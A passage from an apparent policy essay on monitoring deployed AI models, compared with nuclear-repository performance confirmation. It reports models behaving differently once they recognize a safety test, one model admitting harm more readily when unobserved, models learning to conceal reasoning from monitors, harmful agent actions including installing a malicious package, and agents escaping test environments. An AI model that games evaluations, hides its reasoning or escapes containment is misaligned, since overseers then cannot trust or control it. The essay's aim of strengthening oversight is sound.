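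| Measure | Limit set in advance | Response set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Only what the provider puts in its plan | Correct or withdraw a system that no longer complies |
| EU code of practice | Risk levels the developer defines | Incident reports; restriction or withdrawal if the risk is unacceptable |
| California's law | A legal definition of a critical incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
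| White House demand | Occurrence of a security incident | Notify the government and fix the problem |
| Developers' frameworks | Mostly levels of capability | Stronger safeguards |
| Common limits (proposed) | Values of loss and other measures | No further advance until monitoring reaches a milestone |
| Dynamic safety cases (proposed) | Threshold for each indicator | Review of the affected claims |

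Neither Article 72 nor California's law sets a maximum rate of harmful actions, and the EU code lets the developer decide whether to set one. The deadlines also have the same weakness as those in Part 63, because they start only when the developer learns of an incident. In the Philadelphia case, a stricter deadline could have shortened the nine days between discovery and notice, but not the 72 days before discovery. To shorten the time before discovery, a rule would have to require a minimum amount of auditing and a measured catch rate.

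### How a model differs from a mountain

A camera does not change the rate at which water seeps through rock, but a test can change how an AI model behaves. Recent models can often tell a safety test from ordinary work, for instance when the environment looks fake, so good behavior in a test may reveal little about behavior elsewhere.

A model may also behave worse in a test because it recognizes the test. Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 percent, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Their results could mean that the models are still dangerous or that they recognized an exercise. In the original incident, Mythos 5 had also stated that its environment was simulated,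 but it was on the real internet. A developer therefore can't dismiss the harmful actions in those 30 percent of runs just because the models identified the test.

Auditing real tasks avoids part of this difficulty because they give the model no sign of a staged test, which is the main reason the plan above samples ordinary use. But a model might still respond to signs that someone is watching. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the incident, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that outside observers would not see its answers.

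Monitoring can also change later models. If a developer rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to conceal its reasons, which makes the monitor less useful. Anthropic tries not to train on its models' written reasoning for this purpose, but found that it had done so by accident in a fraction of its training runs. Subpart F similarly requires that the tests not impair the repository. The equivalent for an AI program would be a ban on using audit findings in ways that teach a model to evade the audit.

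A developer may also replace a model within months, rather than leave it in place for a century. The old model's baseline is a poor guide to the new model, as the drop from 80 to 30 percent illustrates. By the time Anthropic found the January incident, the model involved was already an older one. A program tied to a single model would have to start over with each replacement.

A developer that keeps a retired model can run it again, whereas DOE could never measure the rain it missed after the 2010 halt. The developer can give the old and new models the same tasks, much as a careful operator runs an old and a new rain gauge side by side. It can also search stored transcripts months after an event, which is how the January incident came to light. It loses that option if it deletes the transcripts to save money or closes the audit team along with the product. A plan should therefore tie the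 program to the service instead of the model and state how long the records will be kept.

An AI program could collect evidence much faster than DOE could, and much more of it. DOE might have needed more than a century to detect a small change in rainfall, but in the audit above, a doubled rate of harmful actions would probably cross the first limit within a month or two. The same arithmetic that left DOE with almost no assurance after 10,000 package-years would rule out rates above about 3 per million after a million audited tasks without a harmful action. The result would also apply directly to the period that matters to current users, because they are using the same model under the same conditions.

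Experiments on a model can also be far more exact than experiments on a mountain, because researchers can return a model to an earlier point and rerun it with one condition changed. After the incidents, Anthropic restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, changed the evidence they saw and watched whether their actions changed. Clearer signs that the environment was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

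Withdrawing a model is also easier than retrieving waste, if the developer runs the model on its own computers. The developer can switch it off in an afternoon, whereas DOE might have needed 30 years to empty its tunnels. But the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded or undo what an agent has already done, such as the installation of the malicious package on 15 systems.

Large samples from one model are less useful for predicting how its successor will behave. A more capable model can find flaws that its predecessor missed, attempt tasks never before assigned to an agent, and argue more convincingly for a bad decision. Ten million clean tasks by the old model would not test any of this, just as a century in ventilated drifts would not test corrosion after the fans stopped. DOE addressed that problem with the thermally accelerated drift. A developer could similarly start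 each new model on a limited number of internal tasks, with no internet access, every action monitored, and the limits already written down.

This would yield evidence about the right model, but under artificial conditions, and the model might notice that they are artificial. It is also riskier than heating a tunnel, because a package in the heated drift could fail without damaging the rest of the repository, whereas an agent that escapes its test environment can harm people outside the test. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during tests of this general kind, in environments that the staff believed had no way out.
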